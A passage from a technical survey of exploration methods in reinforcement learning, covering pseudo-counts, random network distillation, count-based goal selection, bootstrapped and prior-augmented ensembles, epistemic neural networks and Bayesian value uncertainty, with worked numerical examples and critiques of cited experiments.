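Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use a model small enough to check by hand, with four labels whose counts each start at one. If the agent has made ten observations, three of them of a particular label, the model gives that label a probability of $p = 4/14$. One more sighting would raise it to $p' = 5/15$. The total is then $n = (1-p')/(p'-p) = (2/3)/(1/21) = 14$, and the pseudo-count is $pn = 4$, which is the three real sightings plus the label's starting count of one. If the counts had started at zero, the formula would have returned exactly 3.

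The formula becomes useful when the model generalises. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each on or off, and the model multiplies the frequencies of the separate pixels. In ten observations, the agent has seen the left pixel on alone five times and the right pixel on alone five times, but never both on together. The model still gives that unseen picture a probability of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and one sighting would raise it to $(6/11)^2$, or 0.298. Its pseudo-count is therefore 3.7, although it has never occurred. Whether 3.7 is sensible depends on whether the two pixels matter separately or only in combination, and the choice of density model fixes the answer in advance. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed where the generalisation comes from.

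Even a model with accurate probabilities can give a badly wrong count. For example, if a model moves every probability a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new observation, its pseudo-count for a state is $p(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability it gives that state. For a state that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience, a constant $\alpha$ of 0.01 gives 9.9, whether the agent has seen the state a hundred times or a million times. Bellemare and colleagues analyse a case where $\alpha$ shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$, with $n$ the number of observations. The probabilities then converge to the correct values, but after a million observations the pseudo-count is about 1,000 and the true count 100,000. The pseudo-count matches the true count only if $\alpha$ shrinks like $1/n$.

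A test on the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, compared pseudo-counts with real counts. The agent alternated between standing still and pressing "up", for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, rose on average in proportion to the real count, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. By the end, the chicken had reached the top 1,285 times and had been at the start about 140,000 times. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between them was also wrong. An agent could use them to rank places by familiarity, but not to compute a confidence interval.

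The ranking was enough for exploration. Bellemare and colleagues gave their agent a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{N+0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a completely new state and 0.025 after four visits. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very few rewards and many traps, most earlier agents scored close to zero. The new agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms of the first level within 50 million frames.

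A year later, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple density model with a neural network called PixelCNN, which made the conditions on the model harder to meet. The probabilities must sum to one, seeing a state must never lower its probability, and the model must update exactly once per visit, whereas neural networks normally train on batches of stored examples.

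### Counts from coin flips

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided these conditions by dropping the density model. Their method trains an ordinary neural network to predict random labels:

1. Whenever the agent reaches a state, it flips $d$ fair coins, writes the result as a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and stores the list with the state.
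2. The network learns to predict the list from the state, with the squared error as its loss.
3. Nothing about the state determines the coins, so the network cannot get them right. If the agent has stored a state $n$ times with $n$ different lists, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of those lists.
4. The agent squares the $d$ outputs and averages the squares. The result is approximately $1/n$, and its square root is the exploration bonus.

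The last step works because the average of $n$ fair coin flips, each scored $+1$ or $-1$, has a mean square of $1/n$. After one flip, the average is $+1$ or $-1$, so its square is 1. After two flips, the average is $-1$, 0, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean square is $1/2$. After three flips, the average is $\pm 1$ in two of the eight cases and $\pm 1/3$ in the other six, so the mean square is $1/3$. In general, the square of the sum of $n$ flips contains $n$ terms equal to 1 and cross terms that average to zero, so its mean is $n$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the mean square of the average, $1/n$.

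A single coin gives a noisy estimate. After three visits, the squared average of its flips is either 1 or $1/9$, which would imply one visit or nine. Averaging over $d$ coins divides the variance by $d$, so with 100 coins the estimate of $1/3$ has a standard deviation of about 0.04. Any random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 would also work, but Lobel and colleagues proved that coin flips give the least noisy estimate.

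If the network is linear and the data cover every direction, the expected reading for a state $x$ is $x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$, where the rows of $X$ are the stored states. This equals $\lVert\bar q\rVert^2$ in Strehl and Littman's regression learner, and the linear case has the same weakness. For a state unlike anything in the data, the trained network tends to output a value close to zero, which implies an enormous count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that its mean square is 1. A new state then starts with a pseudo-count of about 1, and training removes the second network's effect as visits accumulate.

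The other refinement is to train more often on states with a low estimated count and states the agent has rarely trained on. A state with 1,000 visits appears in the stored data 1,000 times as often as a state with one visit, so uniform sampling would devote most of the training to states that no longer matter for exploration.

To check the counts, Lobel and colleagues used a 42-by-42 grid that the agent sees only as 84-by-84-pixel images. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flipping network's bonuses closely matched those calculated from the true counts. PixelCNN got the overall scale wrong and assigned the same bonus to cells visited once and cells visited 25 times.

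Better counts did not always improve performance. In the version of this world without randomness, the coin-flipping agent did about as well as one using random network distillation, a simpler method that does not estimate a count. It did better than that agent as the experimenters replaced more of the chosen actions with random ones. Similarly, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, all the exploration methods did about equally well at the standard noise level, and the counts helped at higher levels. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later applied the coin-flipping method to language-model reasoning.

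### Elliptical bonuses and random network distillation

An agent can also compute the quantity $x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$ directly, from features that a neural network extracts. This is the *elliptical bonus*. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, study a version called E3B, which dates from 2022. For an observation with features $\phi$, the bonus is

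$$b = \phi^\top C^{-1} \phi, \qquad C = \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top + \lambda I$$

The sum runs over the observations so far in the current episode, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the bonus finite in new directions. The features come from a network that learns to predict which action the agent took between two observations, so they tend to omit details that no action affects.

Suppose there are two features, $\lambda$ is 1, and the agent has made nine observations with features $[1,0]$. Another observation with those features earns a bonus of $1/10$, while one with features $[0,1]$ earns the full 1. An observation with features $[0.6, 0.8]$ earns $0.36/10 + 0.64/1 = 0.68$. If every state had its own feature, a state visited $n$ times would earn $1/(n+\lambda)$, so a bonus of 0.68 corresponds to about half a visit. Malegaonkar and colleagues accordingly describe the bonus as an approximate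 count of positions in navigation tasks with discrete cells. Because $C$ is reset in each episode, the bonus reflects only that episode's visits, not what the agent has learned over its lifetime.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced *random network distillation*, which uses two neural networks. The *target* network has random weights that never change. The *predictor* network learns to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent reaches, and its remaining error is the exploration bonus. This error should be small in states similar to those the predictor has trained on and large elsewhere.

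This prediction error depends on a training setting and on its starting value as well as on the number of visits, so it is not a count. Suppose a predictor has a separate entry for each state, and each visit closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap to the target. After $n$ visits, the squared error is $(1-\eta)^{2n}$ times its starting value, which varies between states. With $\eta = 0.1$, it falls to 12 percent of that value after 10 visits and to less than a billionth after 100. With $\eta = 0.01$, it is still at 13 percent after 100 visits.

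In random network distillation, the target's output is a fixed function of the state, so a predictor could in principle learn it from a single visit. Learning the average result of a noisy action takes many more visits. This may explain why the method fell further behind as noise increased in the tests by Lobel and colleagues. They also found that its bonus varied widely between cells with equal counts and, at high counts, dropped faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

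| Method | What makes two states alike | Reading after $n$ visits if each state had its own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, hash or learned code | they fall in the same cell or share a code | $n$ |
| Ball | their distance is below a radius | $n$ |
| Density model that keeps frequencies | seeing one raises the probability of the other | $n$, plus any starting count |
| Coin-flipping network | the network cannot tell them apart | about $1/n$ |
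| Elliptical bonus | their features overlap | $1/(n+\lambda)$, within the episode |
| Random network distillation | training on one improves the prediction for the other | depends on the learning rate and the starting error |

Every method in the table except the last estimates a count, meaning that the number of visits alone determines its output, at least on average. Random network distillation measures novelty instead. Its error can rank states, but an agent cannot convert that error into a number of visits or a confidence interval.

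The error can also disappear in places the agent has never been, if the predictor learns to copy the target on every input. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading signal as a serious drawback, along with the need to initialise the random network properly. To address the fading, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes a target that samples from a normal distribution instead of producing a fixed output, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but this may be false because one network generates them all and may give similar states similar distributions.

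### Balls around stored states

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method that returns to explicit counting. Each stored state has a count of the stored states within a radius $\rho$ of it, including itself. If a new state has six neighbours within the radius, its count starts at seven and each neighbour's count rises by one. Adding a state requires comparing it with every stored state, but reading a count afterwards takes only a lookup.

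A single radius makes sense only if all coordinates have comparable scales, so the agent divides each coordinate by a measure of its typical spread. These scales then have to stay fixed, because changing them can make the stored counts wrong. Suppose the stored states are 0 and 1, too far apart to be neighbours, and the agent then adds 100. The estimated spread grows so much that 0 and 1 become neighbours, but their counts don't change because neither is a neighbour of 100. Yang and colleagues therefore recompute the scales every 1,000 additions, freeze them once they change by less than 1 percent, and rebuild all the counts.

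Their agent, called SUN, uses the counts to choose goals. It scores a goal $g$ from the current state $s$ as

$$\text{SUN}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the goal's count and $V(s,g)$ is a learned estimate of how reachable it is. If reaching the goal takes $k$ steps for certain, $V$ is $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 10 steps away with a count of 8 scores 0.113, and a goal 60 steps away with a count of 4 scores 0.137, so the agent sets out for the more distant one. Halving the count makes up for as many as 69 extra steps. A goal that the agent cannot reach scores zero, however rare it is. In two grid worlds with unreachable areas, this cut the selection of unreachable goals to about an eighth of the rate with counts alone.

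Yang and colleagues compared the ball counts with "true" counts, which they obtained by dividing each coordinate into 50 bins. On the same data, the ball counts reproduced the overall shape of the visited region at every radius. Agents using ball counts explored nearly as widely as agents using binned counts, provided the radius was not too small, although the binned counts gave somewhat better results in most of the environments. The binned counts also group different states together, so the comparison shows that the two groupings agree, but not that either is correct. In the grid worlds, where states repeat exactly, the ball counts equal the real counts.

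If the radius is too small, almost every ball contains only its own centre, and almost every count is 1. If it is too large, every ball contains much of the stored data, and the counts are again nearly equal. Either way, the agent can no longer use the counts to distinguish between goals, so it prefers whichever is easiest to reach.

Only the first failure occurred in the experiments. With few coordinates, performance changed little for radii from 0.1 to 0.5. The difficulty grows with the number of coordinates $M$, because the volume of a ball is proportional to $\rho^M$. Halving the radius divides the volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight. On the lunar lander with all eight coordinates, the only adequate radius was 0.5, the largest Yang and colleagues tried.

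Across 13 environments with 20 runs each, SUN covered more of the space than two rival methods that estimate novelty from how much several value networks disagree. Its typical coverage score, averaged over training, was 0.86, against 0.79 and 0.74 for the rivals and 0.40 for random actions. Part of that lead comes from how SUN combines novelty with reachability, rather than from its counts.

Approximate counts can guide exploration from images. Density models and coin-flipping networks both guided agents through *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and the coin-flipping network also recovered accurate counts from pictures, although the pictures represented only 1,764 cells. Yang and colleagues consider counts ineffective for images, however they are approximated, because almost every image is unique. Their argument is convincing for counts that use balls drawn around raw images, but too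 strong as a general claim.

### Learned codes, and low counts as a warning

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, so it cannot correct an overestimated value by trying the action and seeing the outcome. Optimism would be harmful here, so the agent uses the same count to apply a penalty instead of a bonus, lowering the value of actions that are rare in the data.

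*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses learned codes to count state-action pairs. A neural network compresses a state and action into 64 numbers and splits these into four parts. Each part has a *codebook* of 256 typical vectors, and the network replaces the part with the label of the nearest vector. A state-action pair becomes a sequence of four labels, such as 17, 203, 4, 88, and the agent counts how often each sequence occurs. The sequence has four labels no matter how many coordinates the state has, though about 4.3 billion sequences are possible.

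The penalised value is

$$Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{\beta \ln t}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the training step. If $\beta \ln t$ is 2, an action with an estimate of 5 is worth 3 to the agent after one sighting and 4.8 after a hundred. Chen and colleagues want the penalty to be strong early in training and weaker later. The factor $\ln t$ grows, however, so the penalty weakens only where the counts rise fast enough to outweigh it.

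Ordinary training updates only the nearest vector in a codebook, so vectors that start far from the data may never move, and the agent loses detail. Chen and colleagues use *fuzzy clustering*, in which each data point updates every vector, with weights proportional to one over the squared distance. With three vectors at distances 1, 2 and 2, the weights are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Another factor gives rarely used vectors larger updates. The share of vectors in use rose from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent. In the task they used for this comparison, learning failed to converge without the fuzzy update, and also with only one or two codebooks.

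There is little evidence that the codes give correct counts. In small grid worlds, the agent's totals matched the true ones exactly over 10,000 steps, but the states there were already discrete. The test therefore showed that the totals were stored accurately, not that the learned codes group the right states together.

The indirect evidence comes from 15 simulated movement tasks, where the method averaged 83.3, against 78.5 for an earlier method that counts on a fixed grid, and scored higher on 13 of them. Its largest gains came in two mazes outside this set, where it scored 179 against 104 and 232 against 134. On the movement tasks, though, a method that takes its penalty from random network distillation averaged 82.3. That one-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so counting had no clear advantage over a plain measure of novelty on these tasks.

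## How can an agent represent uncertainty about its own value estimates?

A count measures how familiar an action is. To choose between actions, an agent also needs to know how wrong its value estimates could be, and whether an error of that size would change its choice. Suppose the rules of one slot machine cap its prize at 1, and the agent already knows that another machine always pays 5. A count-based agent that has never played the first machine gives it the largest possible exploration bonus, although no outcome could make it the better choice.

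The mismatch between counts and uncertainty can be large even in a very simple problem. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point to problems where the reward is a linear function of the action. Suppose an action is a number $x$ that gives a reward of $x\theta$ plus noise, with $\theta$ unknown, and the agent has tried $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ a hundred times each but never $x = 0$ or $x = 3$. Both untried actions have a count of zero, so counts don't distinguish them. But $x = 0$ has an average reward of 0 whatever $\theta$ is, so the agent has nothing to learn from trying it, while its estimate for $x = 3$ is three times as uncertain as its estimate for $x = 1$.

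### A posterior over values, and ways to act on it

A posterior over Q-values gives each action a distribution over its possible true values instead of a single estimate. The simplest way to store this distribution is as a short list of plausible values, such as the estimates from an ensemble of four value estimators.

| Action | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) |
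|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.05 | 0.11 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4.75 | 1.92 |

A greedy agent compares the means and takes A. If B is really worth 6, the agent loses 0.95 on every choice and never learns that B is better.

An optimistic agent adds a multiple of the spread to each mean. With a multiple of one, B scores 6.67 and A scores 5.16, so the agent takes B. It would take B with any multiple above about 0.17, but in general the designer's choice of multiple determines how much the agent explores.

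*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, draws one plausible set of value estimates from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Members 1 and 3 value A more highly, and members 2 and 4 value B more highly, so an agent that picks a member at random and follows it takes B half the time. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* explains that uncertainty about an action's value becomes variance in the sampled estimate, which leads the agent to try the action. Once the agent has tried B often enough, the four estimates for B converge. If they settle near 4, every member prefers A and the agent stops trying B.

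In 1998, Dearden, Friedman and Russell introduced Bayesian Q-learning, which adds a posterior over Q-values to tabular Q-learning. For each state and action, the agent assumes that the returns follow a bell curve with unknown mean and width, and it keeps a distribution over the two. The mean is the Q-value, and the agent's uncertainty about it is epistemic. The width describes the randomness of the returns, which is aleatoric.

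One rule for choosing an action uses the *value of perfect information*, which is the expected gain from learning an action's exact value. Learning that A is worth 4.9 or 5.2 wouldn't change the agent's choice, because both numbers are above B's mean of 4.75, so the information about A is worth 0. Learning B's value would help if it turned out to be 7 or 6, which exceed A's mean by 1.95 and 0.95. The average gain over the four estimates for B is 0.725. The rule adds this to B's mean, giving 5.475 against 5.05 for A, so the agent chooses B. If the four estimates for B were 2, 3, 4 and 5, B would still be ten times as uncertain as A, but the information would be worth 0 because none of the estimates is above 5.05.

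A posterior over values describes the agent's uncertainty about average returns, while *distributional reinforcement learning* methods learn the whole distribution of returns, which describes their randomness. Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference, which is easy to miss, with a fair coin. After ten heads and ten tails, a posterior over the chance of heads is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which falls to about 0.01 after a thousand of each. The distributional estimate puts half its weight on heads and half on tails in both cases, so it doesn't narrow as the agent learns.

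### Bayesian regression on a network's last layer

Bayesian Q-learning keeps a separate distribution for every entry in a table. With a neural network, a common shortcut is to be Bayesian about the last layer only. The earlier layers turn a state into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and the last layer computes a weighted sum for each action, $Q(s,a) = w_a^\top \phi(s)$. If the features stay fixed, this is ordinary linear regression, and there is an exact formula for the posterior over the weights. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training targets and a prior variance of $\sigma_0^2$ for each weight, the uncertainty in a prediction is

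$$\mathrm{Var}[Q(s,a)] = \phi(s)^\top \Sigma_a\, \phi(s), \qquad \Sigma_a = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\Big)^{-1}$$

where the sum runs over the transitions in which the agent took action $a$.

When both variances are 1, this is the elliptical bonus, computed over all of the agent's experience with that action instead of one episode. The regression also adds a scale, because the square roots of the variances are in units of reward and the agent can compare them with the gap in reward between two actions. In the earlier example with nine observations of $[1,0]$, these square roots are 0.32 for $[1,0]$ and 1 for $[0,1]$.

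The variance, like the length of $\bar q$ in Strehl and Littman's learner, depends on the visited states but not on the rewards, so it measures how certain the estimate is if the linear model is right.

That assumption can easily fail while the network is still learning its features. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, tested a last-layer method from 2018, Bayesian deep Q-networks, on Deep Sea with a 20-by-20 grid. The method never found the reward in 10,000 episodes and did no better than a plain *deep Q-network* (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network and no measure of uncertainty. Vashishtha's main explanation is that the network has trained only on unrewarded states and gives unvisited states features close to zero. If an unvisited state gets the features $[0.1, 0]$ in the example above, its variance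 is 0.001, a hundredth of that for the state the agent has seen nine times. The features also change with every training step, so the matrix $\Sigma_a$ mixes old features with new ones. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two causes.

### The same regression, one transition at a time

A *Kalman filter* is an engineering method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. In July 2026, Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić (2026), in *Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, used one to track the weights of a value function. By the Bellman equation, a reward is a noisy measurement of the difference between the value of the current state and the discounted value of the next. If the value is $\theta^\top\phi(s)$ and $h = \phi(s) - \gamma\phi(s')$, the standard filter updates the weights and their covariance $\Sigma$ after each transition:

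$$K = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top \Sigma h + R}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + K\,(r - h^\top\theta), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K h^\top \Sigma$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error. The gain $K$ replaces the learning rate $\eta$. It is large when the weights are uncertain and small when the noise variance $R$ is large. In the simplest case, with one unknown weight, one feature equal to 1, a discount factor of 0, and an initial weight variance and noise variance both equal to 1, the gain is $1/2$ for the first reward, $1/3$ for the second and $1/4$ for the third. The weight's variance after each reward equals the gain for that reward.

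Arnaoutis and colleagues tested the filter on two engineering problems:

- In the first, a controller brings a weight on a damped spring to rest. Control theory gives the exact answer here, and when estimating state values the filter came closer to it in fewer episodes than temporal-difference learning with a fixed rate of 0.1.
- In the second, the agent sets each of ten segments of a heated wall to hot or cold, to reduce the heat that flowing fluid carries across a cavity. Both methods found equally good settings, which cut a standard measure of heat transfer from 2.23 to about 0.63. The filter's advantage was that nobody had to tune a learning rate for it.

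The paper gives rules for Thompson sampling and for adding a multiple of the spread to the value estimate, but the agents it tested explored with epsilon-greedy. The results therefore show that the filter learns well, but not whether its uncertainty helps exploration. In the spring problem, the posterior sometimes excluded the true weight. Arnaoutis and colleagues attribute this to treating the target as fixed while the exploring policy kept changing it. As in last-layer regression, rewards do not enter the formula for the covariance, so the variance kept shrinking whatever rewards the agent received.

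The method assumes the value is a linear function of features the designer chose, such as the square of the weight's position. It also needs a prior for the function's coefficients and a noise level, which was 0.01 in most of these tests. The theory allows nonlinear models, but every experiment used a linear one.

### Bootstrapped ensembles

An ensemble needs no formula for the posterior. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, built one on the *bootstrap*, a statistical method that estimates how uncertain a result is by recomputing it on random resamples of the data. Their agent works as follows:

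1. The network has shared lower layers and then splits into $K$ separate *heads*, each of which outputs its own Q-values.
2. The agent stores each transition with $K$ random flags that determine which heads will train on it.
3. Each head learns from targets computed with its own earlier estimates, so a difference between heads about a later state carries over to earlier states.
4. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes that head's preferred action until the episode ends.

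Staying with one head gives the agent deep exploration. In the corridor with 20 steps, suppose the heads are evenly split in every cell about which action is better. An agent that picked a new head at each step would choose at random in each cell, like a dithering agent, while an agent that stays with one head follows a consistent plan. In tests on corridors of increasing length, the version that stayed with one head learned in a reasonable time, but a version that picked a new head at every step did not. No head has to start with the correct route, as long as some head happens to rate the untried action more highly at the furthest cell the agent has reached.

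On 49 Atari games, the agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30 percent faster than an ordinary DQN, although its best scores were similar. Oddly, the share of the data that each head trained on made almost no difference, so Osband and colleagues trained every head on all of it. The main Atari agent therefore didn't use the bootstrap resampling that the method is named after. Its heads differed because they started from different random weights and learned from their own targets.

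Another popular shortcut is *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network and uses the variation in its output as a measure of uncertainty. Osband and colleagues proved in 2018 that this variation is the same whether the network trains on one copy of a dataset or a thousand. An agent that relies on dropout therefore cannot become more certain by repeating an observation.

### When no reward has arrived

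An ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights can lose its disagreement. An agent in the corridor that has not yet reached the end has stored only rewards of 0, so every resample of them is also all zeros. The members learn to predict 0 for the states the agent has visited, and a network trained only to output 0 may well output 0 everywhere. If so, all members value every action at 0, including actions the agent has never tried, and the spread is 0 as well. Adding a multiple of the spread then changes nothing, and Thompson sampling draws the same values every time. Osband and colleagues had already conceded in 2016 that random starting weights would not be enough in every situation.

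The 2018 paper repairs this with *random prior functions*. Each member $k$ gets a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never change, and its estimate is the sum of the two:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Training adjusts only $f_k$, so that the sum fits the data. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the prior.

The ensemble's uncertainty about an untried action depends on how far its trained networks generalise. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and at a state the agent has visited often, the four priors give an action the values 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.9. The true value is 0, so the trained networks learn to output −0.8, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.9, and every member estimates 0. For an untried action, the priors give 1.1, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.7. If the trained networks output 0 for this action, the spread is 0.73, and two of the four members give it a higher value than the known 0. If they apply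 the same corrections as before, the members' estimates are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spread is 0.08.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method needs no such luck. Osband and colleagues show that fitting a member to targets with fresh random noise, together with a randomly drawn prior, produces an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. Take a single unknown value, with a prior variance of 1 and noise of variance 1. After $n$ observations, each member's estimate is the sum of $n$ noisy targets and one random prior value, divided by $n + 1$. Its variance across members is

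$$\frac{n}{(n+1)^2} + \frac{1}{(n+1)^2} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The first term comes from the noise in the targets and the second from the random prior. Before the first observation the terms are 0 and 1, so an ensemble without the prior would show no uncertainty about a value it has no data on. After nine observations they are 0.09 and 0.01, so that ensemble's uncertainty would be nearly right.

In tests on Deep Sea with up to 60 rows, only the ensemble with added priors kept learning as the grid grew. Its learning time was roughly proportional to the cube of the number of rows. Methods that add a bonus based on counts needed far longer on large grids, even when they were given the exact visit counts. In a second test, the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, with a small penalty for every movement and no reward until the pole was upright. The ensemble with priors learned the task, and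 no other method in the comparison ever scored above zero. Penalising each network for drifting from its initial weights, which is another way to keep a prior, hardly helped.

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that the random networks usually used as priors work poorly, because the uncertainty can vanish in gaps between clusters of data. They also found that the prior adds noise to the targets used to train the value estimate.

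Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the agent has to replace its ordinary learning algorithm with an ensemble. Their method leaves the main value estimate unchanged and trains separate networks to learn random value functions whose correct values are known. Each action's bonus is the largest error among these networks. The error is already large before the agent first takes an action, which gives it a reason to try that action. A bonus added to the reward raises an action's value only after the agent has received the bonus. The method beat bootstrapped DQN and two reward-bonus methods on several standard exploration problems. However, its errors concern random functions, so they do not measure the agent's uncertainty about the real rewards.

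### One network with a random index

Training an ensemble of $K$ separate networks takes $K$ times as much computation as training one. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define a more general type of network, which takes a random number or vector $z$, the *epistemic index*, as an extra input. The variation of its output $f(x,z)$ with $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is the special case where $z$ is a whole number between 1 and $K$, as *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out. In the four-member example, the second member's output for $B$ is $f(B,2) = 7$. An agent that draws one $z$ and acts on the result is using Thompson sampling.

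The definition lets us tell ignorance from randomness using only predictions. Suppose a network predicts that a random person is equally likely to call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. People may be evenly split, or they may all agree on an answer the network has not yet learned. These two cases lead to different predictions about what two people would say. If people are split, the chance that both say "rabbit" is 0.25. If the network is ignorant, half of the values of $z$ give "rabbit" for certain and the other half give "duck", so the chance of two rabbits is 0.5 and the chance of one of each is 0. Osband and colleagues prove that a network can predict single labels well and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas accurate joint predictions guarantee nearly optimal decisions.

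They also propose a cheap network of this type, the *epinet*. It adds a small network to an ordinary one:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x), z)$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary network, $\phi(x)$ are its internal features, $\sigma^L$ is trained, and $\sigma^P$ is a fixed random prior, as in the ensemble. The large network $\mu$ runs once per input, and the small networks $\sigma^L$ and $\sigma^P$ can then run for as many values of $z$ as the agent needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer weights than two of them. That test used a fixed set of pictures, whereas an exploring agent chooses its own data. The epinet also takes its features from the ordinary network, so it could in principle have the same weakness as last-layer regression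 if two different states get the same features.

### Imaginary experience as a prior

Vashishtha's own method uses a prior that works with a single network and no fixed random part. It is a prior over the data, using a *Dirichlet process*, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. The idea resembles the Garden of Eden model, in which the agent starts with imaginary visits. At the start of each episode, the agent does the following:

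1. It draws 50 imaginary transitions, each with a random state, action, reward and next state.
2. It gives random weights to the imaginary transitions and to real ones from its memory.
3. It trains the network for a few steps on the weighted mixture.
4. It follows the resulting values, without further training, until the episode ends.

A new draw gives different values in places where the agent has little real data, so each episode follows a different plausible value function.

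With Vashishtha's setting, the imaginary transitions receive on average $4/(4+n)$ of the total weight, where $n$ is the amount of real data. Their share falls from 100 percent at the start to 50 percent at $n = 4$ and 0.004 percent at $n = 100{,}000$. An agent in Deep Sea soon stores thousands of nearly identical failures, which would make the prior's influence negligible before the agent found the reward. The method therefore raises $n$ according to the size of the temporal-difference errors, so that transitions the network already predicts well barely increase $n$. This keeps the agent exploring but departs from Bayes' rule, under which the thousandth failure counts as much as the first.

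| Test | Measure (lower is better) | Dirichlet-process prior | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, 20 rows | episodes to solve | 602 | 5,210 (ensemble with random priors) |
| RiverSwim | episodes to solve | 27.4 | 7.0 (posterior sampling of whole world models) |
| MountainCar | episodes to solve | 16.8 | 15 (bootstrapped DQN) |
| N-Chain, 10 cells | total shortfall in reward | 153 | 681 (ensemble with random priors) |

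The Deep Sea result is the strongest. The agent solved the task in all ten runs, and it also solved a grid of 50 rows in about 1,925 episodes. When Vashishtha removed the imaginary transitions and kept only the random weights on real data, the agent failed in every run, which confirms that resampling alone does not help before the first reward. The MountainCar scores differ by no more than the variation between runs. The N-Chain result is weak evidence about exploration because the prior favoured the correct action, with imaginary rewards averaging 1 for that action and 0 for the other.

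The method assumes that the designer can generate plausible states. For Deep Sea, this means picking a random cell of the grid. For a video game, the designer would need a way to generate random valid screens, and Vashishtha did not test the method on images. Its main form also assumes that the designer knows the largest possible reward, because the imaginary rewards on Deep Sea are spread evenly between 0 and that maximum. Their average of 0.5 easily outweighs the penalty of 0.0005 for each step towards the goal.

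That optimism was essential. With imaginary rewards averaging 0, the agent solved RiverSwim in every run but never found the goal on the 20-row Deep Sea. With rewards averaging −1, it got stuck at the small downstream reward in 80 percent of RiverSwim runs. This pessimistic agent was as uncertain about the upstream cells as the other agents were, because its imaginary rewards varied just as much, but it valued those cells too low to try them.

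## How should uncertainty about later states affect a choice made now?

An agent can know exactly what an action does and still be unsure of its value, because the value includes rewards many steps ahead. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* illustrates this with a version of Deep Sea in which a chest in the far corner holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. To reach the chest, the agent has to move right in all $N$ rows, with penalties that total 0.01.

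An agent that only exploits never goes to the chest, because on average the chest is worth nothing and the trip carries a penalty. A *myopic* agent explores on purpose, but only when it expects an action to bring reward or immediate information. Once it has learned which action moves right in the first cell, moving right from there again gives it no immediate information, so it also stays away from the chest. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure and heads for it in every episode. An agent using Thompson sampling expects treasure in about half of its episodes, so it can take about twice as long to reach the chest.

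The myopic agent fails because it measures its uncertainty one step at a time. For deep exploration, its uncertainty about the chest has to affect its choice in the first cell, 20 or 50 steps earlier. The Bellman equation already carries rewards back to earlier states, and a similar equation can do the same for uncertainty.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, start from an agent with a posterior over the average rewards and the transition probabilities. One draw from it, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat P$, describes a complete possible world. For a fixed policy $\pi$, that world has definite Q-values:

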